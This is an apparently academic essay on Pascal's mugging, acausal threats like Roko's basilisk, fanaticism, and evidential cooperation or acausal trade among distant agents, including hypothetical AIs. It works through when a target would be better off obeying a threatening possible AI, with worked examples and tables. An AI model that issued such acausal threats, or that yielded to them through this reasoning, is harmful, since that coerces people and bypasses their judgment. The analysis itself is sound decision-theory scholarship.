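The standard reply to Pascal's wager is the many-gods objection, that other gods might reward other conduct. Yudkowsky's 2007 blog post *Pascal's Mugging* includes the example of a "Professor God" who admits only atheists to heaven. If this god has any chance of existing, atheism has infinite expected value too. Yudkowsky thought it easy to argue that the infinities cancel out, since they are all the same size. Strictly speaking, infinity minus infinity is undefined, so the wager provides no basis for choosing,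 but this still defeats it as an argument for belief.

### Pascal's mugging

The post then described a version with finite stakes, which this reply doesn't defeat. A stranger demands $5 and threatens, unless he gets it, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. In this notation, 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents containing that many threes, and 3^^^^3 is far larger still.

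The universal prior penalises long programs, but a very short one can compute 3^^^^3, so the stranger can increase the harm enormously while adding only a few bits to his story. Yudkowsky worried that an AI that reasoned this way would give in, because it would lack the human instinct to dismiss the threat as absurd.

Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) retells the problem as a dialogue, with a reward in place of the threat. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, whose contents are worth one happy day to Pascal. Pascal assigns a probability of 1 in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶) to the man having magic powers and keeping any promise he makes. The mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) happy days. The expected gain is 10¹⁸/10¹⁶ = 100 happy days, which exceeds the one day he would lose, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

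Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) calls these numbers too small to cause trouble, since he would give a random person less than a 1 in 10¹⁸ chance of having such powers. Even a promise to save 10¹⁰⁰ lives is worth little if the full story takes more than 332 bits to specify, because its probability is then below 2⁻³³², or about 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The difficulty starts with a number like 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰, because the same reply would require a story about 10¹⁰⁰ bits long, and the mugger's story isn't that complicated.

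Pascal could also say that the more the mugger promises, the less he believes him, as he does when Hiller and Hasan (2023) continue the dialogue in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*. Pascal puts the chance of receiving x days of bliss at 1/(10⁶ × (x + 1,000)), so no promise is worth more than a millionth of a day. He also thinks the mugger will promise x days with probability 1/2ˣ. The mugger answers that whenever he promises x days, 2ˣ of his colleagues silently promise the same. Once x is large, each possible value of x now adds almost a millionth of a day, and there are infinitely many values, so the total has no limit. Pascal can choose a probability that falls faster, but he admits that his only reason is to keep his wallet.

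A hypothetical agent makes no promise. Hiller and Hasan's mugger exploits this too, by telling readers to imagine that he is secretly the next person they meet and to give that person their wallet.

### Adding up the threats

According to the cancellation argument, for every agent that would punish someone for doing nothing, another could punish her for acting. Roko's AI would punish people who didn't help to build it, but a different AI could punish those who did. A person who considers only Roko's AI ignores the opposing threat.

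To count both sides, take some act that costs c, and number the possible agents 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let sᵢ be +1 if agent i wants her to perform the act and −1 if it wants her not to. Performing the act is worthwhile when

Σ sᵢ × pᵢ × Δᵢ × Hᵢ > c.

Two agents with opposite demands cancel exactly only if the product p × Δ × H is the same for both.

Suppose agent A demands the act and has a 1 in a million chance of existing, while agent B forbids it and has a 0.9 in a million chance. Both have a Δ of 0.01 and threaten the same harm, and doing the act reduces utility by 5.

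| Harm threatened | A's threat is worth | B's threat is worth | Net incentive to act | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 10 | 9 | 1 | Refuse A |
| 5 billion | 50 | 45 | 5 | Either |
| 1 trillion | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 | Obey A |

B removes nine tenths of A's leverage in every row. This protects the target when the harm is a billion, but not when it is a trillion. At a trillion, she should refuse A only if the two probabilities differ by less than 1 part in 2,000, and at 10¹⁸, only if they differ by less than 1 part in 2 billion. Near-cancellation is therefore not enough to protect her when the stakes are unbounded.

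Yudkowsky rejected the cancellation argument because he saw no mathematical requirement that the chance of the mugger saving a vast number of people equal the chance of his killing them. Even if the two chances were equal beforehand, the mugger's statement that he would save them would make one at least slightly more likely than the other, and that slight difference would then dominate the decision.

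With infinitely many possible agents, the sum may not have a value. Suppose the first agent has a probability of 1/2 and threatens a harm of 4, the second has a probability of 1/4 and threatens 16, and the probability keeps halving and the harm quadrupling with each further agent. If their demands alternate and each Δ is 1, the sum is 2 − 4 + 8 − 16 and so on. The running total goes 2, −2, 6, −10, and swings more widely with every agent added, so the question of whether the agents cancel out has no answer.

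### What might break the symmetry

People who take the basilisk seriously usually accept that an AI with the opposite demand is possible, but think it is less likely. One reason is that some demands benefit the agent that makes them. An AI that wants to exist gains when people help to build it, but it is harder to see what any AI would gain by punishing the people who built it.

A rival could gain, however, because helping one possible AI may keep the others from existing. Two AIs can make opposite demands without having opposite goals, as long as both want the same galaxy. So an AI with an odd goal, such as covering the universe with water planets, could have a rival that makes the opposite demand, even if no AI has exactly the opposite goal. An agent that dislikes extortion might also punish people who give in to it, since giving in encourages more threats.

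Another reason is that some demands are focal, meaning that many people think of them independently. Far more people have read about an AI that punishes those who fail to build it than about one that punishes its builders. A threatener has reason to choose a demand that its targets can guess. But a demand's popularity among people who have never observed such an AI is weak evidence about whether any AI will want to make threats.

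Some agents are also more likely to be built than others, though this may favour refusing demands. If developers try to give AI systems human values and partly succeed, AIs that care about people might be the largest single group of possible AIs, even if they are a minority. Most of them would presumably want people to ignore threats.

Each of these considerations suggests a direction, but we can't reliably estimate how strongly. In the example above, where the harm is a trillion, raising B's probability from 0.9 to 1.1 in a million changes the net incentive from +1,000 to −1,000. Nobody can estimate the chance of a particular hypothetical agent to within 20%, so the evidence is too weak to show even which of the two agents the target should obey.

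A mugger who states his threat aloud provides a little more evidence. One reader of Yudkowsky's original post remarked that typing "QWERTYUIOP" might cause somebody outside our simulation to kill a vast number of people, but might equally save them. Another replied that the mugger's case is different, because he has said what he will do and people keep their word more often than chance would predict. A third doubted that this applies to a being that claims not to be an ordinary person. If that claim is false, the mugger has already lied to get money.

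Hiller and Hasan argue that the mugger's claim is evidence against his having the powers, since a being with such powers would be unlikely to want a wallet. If con men make claims like this 100 times as often as real wizards would, hearing one divides the odds that he is a wizard by 100. This alone doesn't protect Pascal, because the mugger can promise 100 times as much. A silent, hypothetical agent makes no statement whose honesty one could assess.

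The cancellation argument doesn't justify ignoring every small risk. Hiller and Hasan's Pascal accepts that driving his car is slightly more likely to harm the world through its emissions than to help it. He also accepts that he is less likely to be knocked out if he steps away from the mugger. In these cases, ordinary evidence shows which act is more dangerous. The argument applies only where no such evidence connects the act to the enormous outcome.

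### Agents nobody has thought of

The target has also overlooked most of the possible agents. Hiller and Hasan argue that the mugger tricks Pascal into including one remote possibility in his calculations, making it "decision-theoretically salient", while leaving out its counterparts. For example, a bystander might give Pascal the same 1,000 quadrillion happy days because he refused to pay. Pascal can't list every such possibility. But Hiller and Hasan say he may ignore the unlisted rewards if he has no reason to think that those for paying are worth more in total than those for refusing. They concede that if the totals do differ, perhaps he should pay.

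The argument is weak where it treats the two totals as equal just because there is no reason to think that one is larger. Weatherson made a similar complaint about Elga's indifference principle. If Pascal knew that the totals were equal, he should keep his wallet, because its value would break the tie. But if he can't compare the totals, the value of the wallet may not settle what he should do.

One way to represent this kind of ignorance is with imprecise probabilities, which are ranges instead of single numbers. Hiller and Hasan's Pascal briefly tries this, putting the mugger's chance of delivering at no more than 1 in 10 quadrillion, with a lower limit barely above zero. The mugger accepts a range but objects to a lower limit so close to zero.

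Using probability ranges gives the target more room to refuse, but how much depends on her decision rule. Suppose the probabilities of A and B could each be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.1 in a million. One cautious rule recommends an act only if it does better on every pair of probabilities in those ranges. If the harm is a billion, obeying A gains between −3 and 3 before subtracting the 5 she loses by obeying, so she should refuse. If the harm is a trillion, the net result is between −3,005 and 2,995. Neither choice is better on every pair, so the rule permits her to ignore A but doesn't show that obeying would be a mistake.

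A stricter rule compares the worst cases. Suppose each agent harms 1% of those who defy it and nobody who obeys. With a harm of a trillion, her worst expected loss is 11,000 if she refuses A and 11,005 if she obeys, so she refuses. But if the upper limit on A's probability were 1.2 in a million instead of 1.1, her worst expected loss from refusing would be 12,000, and she would obey. The decision depends on the ends of the probability ranges, which are as hard to justify as exact probabilities.

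Unawareness of some possible agents makes these difficulties worse. A person can estimate a range for each agent she has imagined, but the next one she thinks of may shift the total in either direction. Hiller and Hasan's Pascal revises his probabilities when he hears about the mugger's colleagues, and the mugger calls this ad hoc. Pascal could fairly answer that he had never considered them. But if his estimates change whenever someone describes a new being, he has little reason to rely on them before the next description. This uncertainty is harmless if the stakes are modest, because the unknown agents can't then change the total much. If the stakes are unbounded, the range of possible totals can include both large positive and large negative values.

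### Ways to limit tiny probabilities

One could instead stop tiny probabilities from controlling the decision in either direction. One simple way is to give utility an upper and a lower bound. If no outcome can be worse than a loss of a billion, A's net leverage in the example never exceeds 1, so nobody should pay 5 because of it. Even without B, the target could ignore any agent for which p × Δ is below 5 in a billion.

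If utility is bounded, additional suffering must eventually stop mattering much. *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2020) gives examples in which this seems wrong. Suppose the suffering of 10¹⁰ people for a year is close to the bound, and compare two gambles on a fair coin. In the first, 10¹⁰ people suffer for a year if it lands heads, and one person has an enjoyable day if it lands tails. In the second, 10⁸⁰ people suffer if it lands heads, and one person has two enjoyable days if it lands tails. Someone with bounded utility would tend to prefer the second, because the extra suffering hardly counts while the extra enjoyable day does. So a bound intended to deal with muggers also changes choices that involve no tiny probabilities.

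Another method is to ignore any outcome whose probability is below some threshold, such as one in a billion. Beckstead and Thomas point out that the result depends on how finely one describes the outcomes. An event that is certain could happen in a trillion different ways, each with a probability below the threshold. The same problem affects hypothetical agents. A one in a million chance of some AI that punishes refusal is above the threshold. But if the target divides this chance equally among 10,000 detailed designs, each has a one in 10 billion chance, and she ignores them all.

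Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ranking a gamble's outcomes from worst to best and ignoring only the two extremes, except to break ties. If the threshold is 1%, the target ignores the worst 1% and the best 1%. The repaired rule no longer depends on how she describes the outcomes, but the choice of threshold matters enormously. A chance just below the threshold of improving 10⁸⁰ lives is no better than a chance just above it of improving one life. Long shots above the threshold also remain attractive. With a threshold of 0.00001, a 0.000011 chance of a large enough finite prize beats a guaranteed fortune. A threatener that can make itself seem probable enough to pass the threshold therefore regains all its leverage.

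The economist Robin Hanson proposed lowering the probability of the mugger's story in proportion to the number of people at stake. If a vast number of people exist, very few of them can be in a position to decide the fate of all the others. Before looking at any evidence, you should therefore think it about N times less likely that you can decide the fate of N people. If the mugger claims a thousand times as many victims, his story becomes a thousand times less likely, so p × H stays the same and he gains nothing.

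*Pascal's Muggle* describes two drawbacks of this penalty. For a large enough N, no evidence that a human brain could take in would make the mugger's story probable, even if he tore open the sky and showed you his control panel. You would also have to reject a well-confirmed theory of physics if it implied that our descendants could create a vast enough number of people, since that would give us too much influence over the future.

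The penalty is less absurd at realistic scales. Yudkowsky supposed that the universe could eventually contain 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that its future depends on the roughly 10¹¹ people who have lived on Earth so far. He put the prior probability of being one of those people at around 10⁻⁶⁸. About 226 bits of evidence would overcome this, and looking around a room provides far more. In the mugger's case, the penalty means that the size of his promise no longer matters, but the strength of his evidence still does. If the hole in the sky is a billion times likelier when he is telling the truth, seeing it multiplies the expected number of lives saved by a billion, which is a good reason to pay him $5.

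Yudkowsky found it odd to hand over money while almost certain it would do no good. He thought Hanson's rationale was the best available, but still combined the penalty with the usual complexity penalty, because otherwise the sum over all possible promises might not converge. He described the problem as wide open.

Hanson's reasoning is about influence over many other people, so it doesn't obviously apply to an acausal threat to torture only its target for an enormous number of years. A defender could count years of life instead of people, because very few of all the years people live can contain a decision that determines what happens in so many other years. This extends the idea beyond its original justification, but it would remove the advantage of threatening a longer punishment.

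### The case for fanaticism

Fanaticism is the view that a tiny probability of a large enough good or harm outweighs any certain modest one. Wilkinson's *In defense of fanaticism* (2022) argues that the alternatives are worse, because people who reject fanaticism must turn down attractive trade-offs and let their ranking of gambles depend on remote events that nobody can affect, such as those in ancient Egypt.

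Beckstead and Thomas illustrate the first problem with a story in which you are on your deathbed and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth 10 years that works with probability 0.999. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each exchange multiplies the prize by 10 and makes the ticket only 0.1% less likely to work, so each seems worth accepting. After 50,000 exchanges, you hold a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ happy years that has less than 1 chance in 10²¹ of working, so you almost certainly die straight away.

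You can avoid this only if you refuse one of the exchanges or deny that the final ticket is better than the first, even though each ticket was better than the one before. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects is reckless (their word for fanatical), timid, or non-transitive. A theory is timid if, at some point, no increase in the prize can make up for a tiny decrease in its probability. It is non-transitive if it rejects the principle that when A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C. There are matching versions for harms, where a reckless person would accept 1,000 years of certain misery to avoid a one in a trillion chance of some much longer period. Acausal threats rely on this negative form of recklessness.

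The problem of remote events is clearest when value is bounded. If enough good things had already happened in other galaxies, the world might be so close to the upper bound that lifting a billion people out of extreme poverty would add only trivial value. Beckstead and Thomas find this deeply implausible. Their objection relies on a principle that Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, calls Separability: if one gamble is better than another, it remains better when the same unaffected events in a distant galaxy are added to both. Separability implies fanaticism when combined with the modest assumption that a much higher chance of many more happy lives is better than a small chance of a few.

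Russell shows that Separability also leads to a contradiction. Let gamble W create 2 happy lives with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Gambles X and Y have the same probabilities but create one fewer life in each case, so W is better than either. By Separability, two copies of W, one here and one in a distant galaxy, are better than X here and Y there.

An extra coin toss can link the gambles. On heads, X creates one life and Y creates one fewer than twice as many as W. On tails, they swap. Each still has the right probabilities, but together they always create exactly twice as many lives as W. Two copies of W do too, so the supposedly better pair always has the same result as the worse one.

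In its general form, separability therefore can't support fanaticism, but Russell found that restricted versions can if one adds stronger assumptions. He did not claim to know whether fanaticism is true, and judged all the consistent views "very strange". In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson replied that the premises of a closely related argument can still be justified. According to a summary of *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Christian Tarsney argues that rejecting fanaticism conflicts with principles as plausible as the claim that for every outcome, a better one and a worse one are possible.

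Fanaticism has serious problems too. Beckstead and Thomas argue that it conflicts with plausible principles about when one gamble is better than another. It also makes any chance of an infinite reward, however small, better than any finite reward, which brings back Pascal's wager and its problem of many possible gods. They also argue that fanaticism is hard to escape even for someone who is unsure about it. If she handles uncertainty about values by maximising expected utility, even a slight credence in a reckless theory makes her reckless. A target who is 99% confident that harms are bounded might therefore still have to act as though harms were unbounded.

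Even if she accepted fanaticism, she would not have to obey any particular agent. Fanaticism implies that, however improbable an agent is, a large enough threatened harm would justify complying if nothing opposed it. It doesn't establish whether A is more probable than B, and if she can't tell, larger stakes only make a wrong choice worse.

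## Can one strategy serve many possible agents at once?

One strategy can serve many possible agents at once if their wishes are compatible and either a little effort does a lot for each of them or they all follow the same compromise. Someone who doesn't know which agents exist could divide her effort among them, but often the best choice is to put it all towards one agent. She could instead act on a compromise utility function, a weighted combination of several agents' utility functions that they all agree to maximise. This could achieve more, but only if agents she will never meet also follow the compromise.

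### Dividing effort

Suppose she considers three possible agents, A, B and C. She multiplies p, Δ and H for each, and finds that working entirely for A is worth 0.5, for B 0.3 and for C 0.2. If each agent's response is proportional to the effort it receives, every hour is worth most when spent on A, so she should spend all her time on A. Splitting it 50/30/20 would earn only 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. Someone makes the same mistake if they guess tails 40% of the time because a coin lands tails 40% of the time, when always guessing heads would be right more often.

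Uncertainty alone therefore gives her no reason to spread her effort, but diminishing returns can. Suppose each agent's response grows with the square root of the effort, so that a quarter of her time earns half the full reward. She then has to maximise

0.5√a + 0.3√b + 0.2√c,

where a, b and c are the shares of her time and add up to 1. At the best division, she can't gain by moving a little time from one agent to another. This happens when the shares are proportional to the squares of the weights, which are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. She gives about 66% of her time to A, 24% to B and 11% to C, and earns 0.62.

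| Payoff grows with | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| effort | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| effort to the power 0.9 | 99.4% | 0.6% | 0.01% |
| the square root of effort | 66% | 24% | 11% |
| the logarithm of effort | 50% | 30% | 20% |

Returns must diminish quickly to change the division much. With an exponent of 0.9, A still gets nearly everything. Nobody knows how quickly the returns in an imagined agent's gratitude would diminish, so the right division is uncertain, as are the agents themselves.

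Risk aversion has the same effect as diminishing returns. Suppose exactly one of the three agents exists, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and pays her in proportion to the effort she gives it, but her utility is the square root of what she receives. The calculation and the resulting shares are then the same.

A bargain can also divide a budget among several agents. If A, B and C had contributed 50%, 30% and 20% of a shared budget, each could withdraw its contribution, so none would accept less than that contribution could buy. Imagined agents have contributed nothing they could withdraw, so this reason for dividing the budget doesn't apply to them.

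### All-or-nothing and conflicting demands

Some agents may reward only full compliance. Suppose A responds only if it gets at least 60% of her effort, B only if it gets at least 50%, and C only if it gets at least 40%. A 50/30/20 split then satisfies none of them. She does best by giving A 60% and C 40%, which is worth 0.7, even though B has more weight than C. Roko's imagined AI is an extreme case, since a donor who satisfied it would have no spare money for a second agent.

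Demands can also conflict. Suppose each hour she spends on A sets B back by as much as an hour spent on B would have helped. An hour spent on A is then worth 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, the same as an hour spent on C, a minor agent whose wishes no other agent opposes. The conflict removes most of A's leverage, much as opposite threats cancel out.

### Cooperation among similar reasoners

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is the idea that an agent who acts partly on the values of distant, similar reasoners gains evidence that they act partly on hers. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) develops this idea from Hofstadter's superrationality. It begins with a game in which 20 similar players each choose between cooperating, which adds $2 to every other player's payoff, and taking $5 for themselves. Each gets $38 if all cooperate and $5 if none do. A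 player should cooperate if doing so raises the probability that each of the other 19 cooperates by more than 5/38, or about 13 percentage points.

He then extends this reasoning to the universe as a whole:

1. The universe is probably so large that it contains many agents who think about such choices as we do.
2. Some of these agents have different goals from ours, and care about what happens in our part of the universe.
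3. We can sometimes help their goals at little cost to our own, and they can sometimes do the same for us.
4. If we help them, that is evidence that agents who reason like us are helping too.

Suppose an agent cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering is left. She can either reduce it further, which increases her own utility by 1, or create a happy society that makes art and does science, which increases the utility of agents with other goals by 100. Elsewhere, an agent who cares only about art and interesting things has nearly run out of ways to make her world more interesting, but could easily relieve a great deal of suffering. Both agents gain if each helps the other.

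Oesterheld calculates when this is worthwhile in an idealised case. Suppose n agents all make the same choice. Each can either produce b units of utility for itself or produce B units for each of k others picked at random. If they all help, each agent expects to be picked by n × k/n = k of them, so it gets k × B. Helping is therefore better when

k × B > b.

If each agent helps one other, it should help whenever it can advance the other's goals more than its own, giving its own goals no priority. The number of agents who refuse to take part doesn't matter, because their choices don't depend on what this agent does.

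### Why one weighted sum?

Real agents rarely face mirror-image choices, so it is often unclear which action by another agent would correspond to my helping. Oesterheld proposes that all agents maximise the same compromise utility function. He requires this function to rank one prospect at least as high as another whenever every agent does. By a theorem that goes back to the economist John Harsanyi, any such function is a weighted sum of the agents' own utility functions, with no negative weights.

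An agent might prefer a sum that favours her own goals. Suppose two agents each count their own goals double, and each can take 10 units for herself or give the other 15. Each takes 10, because 2 × 10 is more than 15, although both could have had 15. Oesterheld therefore argued for impartial weights, but he had no general proof that biased weights waste opportunities. Treutlein (2023) later proved a version of this claim in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*. Agents who maximise different sums always miss some gain that could have benefited them all, provided that they can trade one goal off smoothly against another and that what each agent contributes to a goal doesn't depend on what the others do.

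Some goals violate the second condition. An agent might want at least one proof of the Riemann hypothesis to exist somewhere but have no use for a second. Agents who share such a utility function can't work out from it alone what each of them should do. In another of Oesterheld's games, 20 similar players can each send in their name, and if exactly five do, those five get $1 billion each. The players all agree on what they want, but the best each can do alone is to send her name with probability 1/4, and then exactly five names arrive only about 20% of the time.

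### Setting the weights

Utility has no natural unit, so giving every utility function an equal weight is not a fair way to combine them. Multiplying all of an agent's utilities by 100 leaves her preferences unchanged but makes her count 100 times as much in the sum.

One remedy is to rescale each agent's utility function to run from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. Oesterheld rejects this because it can leave someone worse off than with no deal. A millionaire who gives a beggar's wishes equal weight gives up half her resources and gets little back. An agent who cares mostly about something very rare also does badly, because other people's choices hardly ever move her utility far from 0. Agents who can foresee losing have no reason to join, so if I adopt such a compromise, that is poor evidence that they have too.

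Oesterheld thought it more promising to rescale the utility functions so that each has the same variance across the possible outcomes. Treutlein found a counterexample with two agents. If both serve only themselves, each gets 0. If the first helps the second, the first gets −1 and the second gets 3, but the second has nothing to offer in return. Both functions already have the same variance, and their sum is highest when the first agent helps, so maximizing the sum leaves the first agent worse off than if both had served only themselves.

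Treutlein would therefore choose the outcome first and work out the weights from it. He favours the Nash bargaining solution, because maximising the product of gains gives everyone a gain whenever that is possible. He also thinks similar agents elsewhere are likely to arrive at such a simple rule. He notes that Google Scholar finds more than ten times as many papers on the Nash solution as on the rival Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. This is weak evidence about other civilisations, as he partly concedes, since the Nash solution was also published first and Nash is better known.

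### What Treutlein's model shows

Treutlein treats each distant civilisation as a player whose type specifies its goals and opportunities. A player knows its own type and has beliefs about everyone else's. Let u(s→t) be what a player of type s does for the goals of type t, and p(s | t) the probability that a player of type t gives to any other player being of type s. With n players, a player of type t expects

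u(t→t) + (n − 1) × Σ p(s | t) × u(s→t),

where the sum runs over all types, including t itself. When n is large, what the player does for itself hardly matters. A compromise then benefits type t if the help it expects from other types is worth more than what it loses when other players of its own type compromise too.

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing its action while the others keep theirs. In this model, that means everyone serves only their own goals. Treutlein therefore uses the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's "dependency equilibrium". This is a set of beliefs about everyone's actions, which may be correlated. Each action a player might take must have the highest expected utility, calculated using what the others are likely to do if the player takes that action. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is a dependency equilibrium if each player believes that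 if she defected, the other would too.

Many outcomes are dependency equilibria. Treutlein proves that any outcome at least as good for every type as a Nash equilibrium is one. In the proof, players believe that if one of them deviated, the rest would go back to serving themselves. So cooperation can be rational given suitable beliefs, but the concept doesn't show that anyone should have those beliefs or which compromise they should expect. If the players' actions are independent, the only dependency equilibria are Nash equilibria, and cooperation is no longer an equilibrium.

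Treutlein also asks how much a compromise is worth when players think most others share their own goals. In his examples, two types with equal resources adopt the Nash bargaining solution.

| Belief that another player has the other goals | Gain with square-root returns | Gain with logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 93% |
| 25% | 5% | 30% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 9% |

The logarithmic column assumes a billion units of resources. The arithmetic is the same as for dividing effort, with beliefs as the weights. A player who gives the other type a probability of 25% spends 10% of its resources on that type's goals if returns grow with the square root of resources, and 25% if they grow logarithmically. Armstrong's "double decrease", in which a less likely partner both gives and receives less, is therefore severe with square-root returns and much milder with logarithmic ones.

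The model assumes finitely many players who all start from the same prior. Treutlein says that relaxing the common-prior assumption might break the analysis, and he doesn't model uncertainty about which compromise the other players will choose. CLR's *Overview* of work on ECL says the subject is not currently one of the organisation's research priorities.

### A deal made before anyone exists

ECL covers only agents who exist and reason alike. In *Acausal trade*, Armstrong considers a deal that includes every possible agent. He imagines a disembodied soul for each utility function. The souls negotiate before the universe begins, without knowing which agents will exist, and agree that whoever does exist will maximise one joint utility function. With equal weights, an agent with almost no chance of existing would count as much as one that was certain to exist, so Armstrong makes each soul's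 weight depend on how likely its agent is to exist.

Armstrong's model, in which raising a partner's utility by x costs x²/2, can illustrate how the deal removes the double decrease. Suppose two agents each have an independent 10% chance of existing. If existing agents trade only with partners who might repay them, each gives 0.1 units at a cost of 0.005. Under the souls' deal, each existing agent gives a full unit at a cost of 0.5, because a gift counts in full even if the agent whose goals it serves doesn't exist. Before the universe begins, each soul expects a net gain of 0.1 × 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 from this deal. Trading only with partners who might repay would give an expected net gain of 0.1 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0095, about a fifth as much.

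But an agent who finds that she exists gives up 0.5 and expects only 0.1 in return. Armstrong asked why she would accept a deal that gives her nothing at the moment she accepts it. He also asked how all possible agents could share a prior, and how much effort each must make to avoid dealing with logically impossible agents. He still did not rule out the deal.

An updateless agent might accept because the policy looked good before she knew she existed. Oesterheld defends a milder version of this attitude with a story about a cake machine. One agent likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and the other likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry. Tomorrow each can either send herself some cake or send the other agent 20% more than that. They don't yet know which flavour the machine will make.

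If one cake of the less preferred flavour is worth 1, each expects 1.5 from keeping her own cake and 1.8 if they always swap. If they agree to send everything to whoever likes the flavour better, each expects 2.2. But once they learn that the machine makes vanilla, the strawberry lover gets nothing by keeping the agreement and would have had 1 without it. Both therefore do better if they commit before they learn the flavour. The two agents in this example exist and know the odds, whereas someone bargaining on behalf of every possible agent would have to invent them.

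### Are the correlations strong enough?

Oesterheld's argument doesn't need strong correlations. If our choice doesn't affect 99.99% of agents, but a billion remain and our cooperating raises each one's probability of cooperating by 1 percentage point, we can expect 10 million more agents to cooperate. He denies that this is Pascal's mugging, because it doesn't rely on one unlikely event with an enormous payoff. Similarly, if each of a million balls in a box independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being blue, the box almost certainly contains many blue balls.

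The comparison works only to the extent that the chances are independent. Much of the doubt about ECL applies to all the agents at once. If our choices are no evidence of what agents with different goals will choose, they are no evidence about any of the billion, and having more agents doesn't help.

The correlations also increase what I give up by compromising. If my compromising makes other agents with my values more likely to compromise, my goals lose their efforts as well as mine. In *Asymmetric ECL*, Finnveden (2023) works out the consequences for a "clipper", which wants paperclips, and a "stapler", which wants staples. The clipper can make six staples with the resources it needs for one paperclip, while the stapler needs the same resources for either. Each believes that following a deal makes the other 10 percentage points more likely to follow it.

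Suppose these are the only two agents and the stapler can choose how many paperclips to make. A deal can benefit both only if the product of each agent's influence over the other and each agent's efficiency at helping the other exceeds 1. Here the product is 0.1 × 0.1 × 6 × 1 = 0.06, so they can't trade.

Now suppose there are vast numbers of each, and following the deal makes others of one's own kind 20 percentage points more likely to follow it. Each agent's own sacrifice becomes negligible beside the sacrifices of others like it. The test becomes

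(0.1 × 0.1 × 6 × 1) / (0.2 × 0.2) = 1.5,

which is more than 1, so a deal is possible. If the two groups are equally large, both gain when each stapler makes between two and three paperclips for every six staples that each clipper makes.

Trade in a large world therefore depends on how an agent's influence over those with other goals compares with its influence over those who share its goals. In this example, the first must be more than about 41% of the second. Finnveden thinks agents will usually have more influence over those who are more like them, which makes trade harder. The best partners decide exactly as the agent does but want something quite different. Oesterheld thinks such partners could be common, because a decision theory such as EDT can be combined with almost any values. That is plausible, but nobody has measured how much a mind's values affect how it thinks about cooperation.

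Some agents might do the opposite of what I do. Oesterheld expects them to be rare, since evolution has little reason to produce them. There is also a mathematical limit on how common they can be, because if A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C always agree.

Finnveden suggests that asymmetric agents can correlate by following the same procedure. Each looks for a joint policy that everyone would expect to benefit from, then does its part. Suppose Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, and Bob can send Alice any amount. If each thinks that following the procedure makes the other 50 percentage points more likely to follow it, Bob might send $2.33, because both then expect to gain about $0.17. But each has to know what the other believes about these influences, and Finnveden doubts whether the procedure still works if everyone is guessing wildly.

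Treutlein has a similar worry. To know what my choice implies about a similar but not identical reasoner, I have to work out what she would infer from her own choice, while she is trying to do the same about me. He therefore sees no principled distinction between ECL and other acausal trade, although he thinks trade based on mutual simulation is probably feasible only for superhuman AI systems.

### Who counts as a partner?

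An agent can be a partner even if it can't repay anyone. In *Invitation to comment on a draft*, Oesterheld explains that agent X may help agent Y even if Y can never help X, because doing so makes it more likely that X will get help from agents that X can never help. Help can also go in a circle, from one agent to a second, then to a third, and back to the first.

In evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), a partner has to reason in a related way. Oesterheld gives the example of playing the donation game with 19 people who make fun of superrationality. A person who cooperates for superrational reasons learns nothing about what those 19 will do. ECL therefore gives weight only to the goals of agents who might cooperate for similar reasons, which excludes most imaginable beings.

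A compromise that includes everyone who qualifies can still be unstable. In one of Treutlein's examples, three agents would get 3 each if they served only themselves. The Nash bargaining solution gives the first two about 4.33 each and the third 5.67, although the third does nothing for the others. If the first two cooperated only with each other, they would get 5 each, so they have reason to exclude the third. Each agent then has to guess which group the others have joined and which compromise they have chosen.

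An excluded agent may even be worse off than if nobody had cooperated. Finnveden imagines three people, each with a button. If Ian presses his, he and Kim lose $1 each and Jo gains $3. If Jo presses hers, she and Kim lose $1 each and Ian gains $3. If Kim presses hers, she loses $1 and the others gain $1 each. If only Ian and Jo press their buttons, they gain $2 each and Kim loses $2. If all three press, the total gain is only $3, so even with transfers, Ian and Jo can't each gain at least $2 unless Kim loses money. Kim would prefer that nobody cooperated, but she can't bring that about by cooperating.

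### Guessing what unknown agents want

Weights are useless without some idea of what the agents want. Oesterheld argues that we can get at least weak evidence about this, mainly by studying how biological and cultural evolution shape values. He admits that we can't formally describe even our own goals, so any compromise we act on will be vague.

Uncertainty about an agent's values reduces its influence, even if its weight is high. Suppose two agents have equal weight. One act would certainly benefit the first by 10 units. Another would benefit the second by 30 if I have understood its values, and harm it by 30 if I have them backwards. If I am 55% confident that I understand them, the second act has an expected value of only 0.55 × 30 − 0.45 × 30 = 3, so I should help the first agent. A compromise will therefore tend to favour agents whose values resemble familiar ones, however many stranger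 agents exist.

Oesterheld offers some rules of thumb for acting without a formula. One is to leave a resource to others when it is only mildly useful to you and very valuable to them. Another is to stay out of disputes where cooperating agents are evenly divided. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who thinks charities on opposite sides of gun control or abortion should agree to give some of their funds to a cause they both support. These rules are sensible even without distant partners, but they are little help in deciding what to do for an agent whose values nobody can guess.

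### Do threateners get a share?

Someone who divides her effort in proportion to p × Δ × H, or by any other rule based on that product, will give threateners a share, because the formula doesn't distinguish threats from offers.

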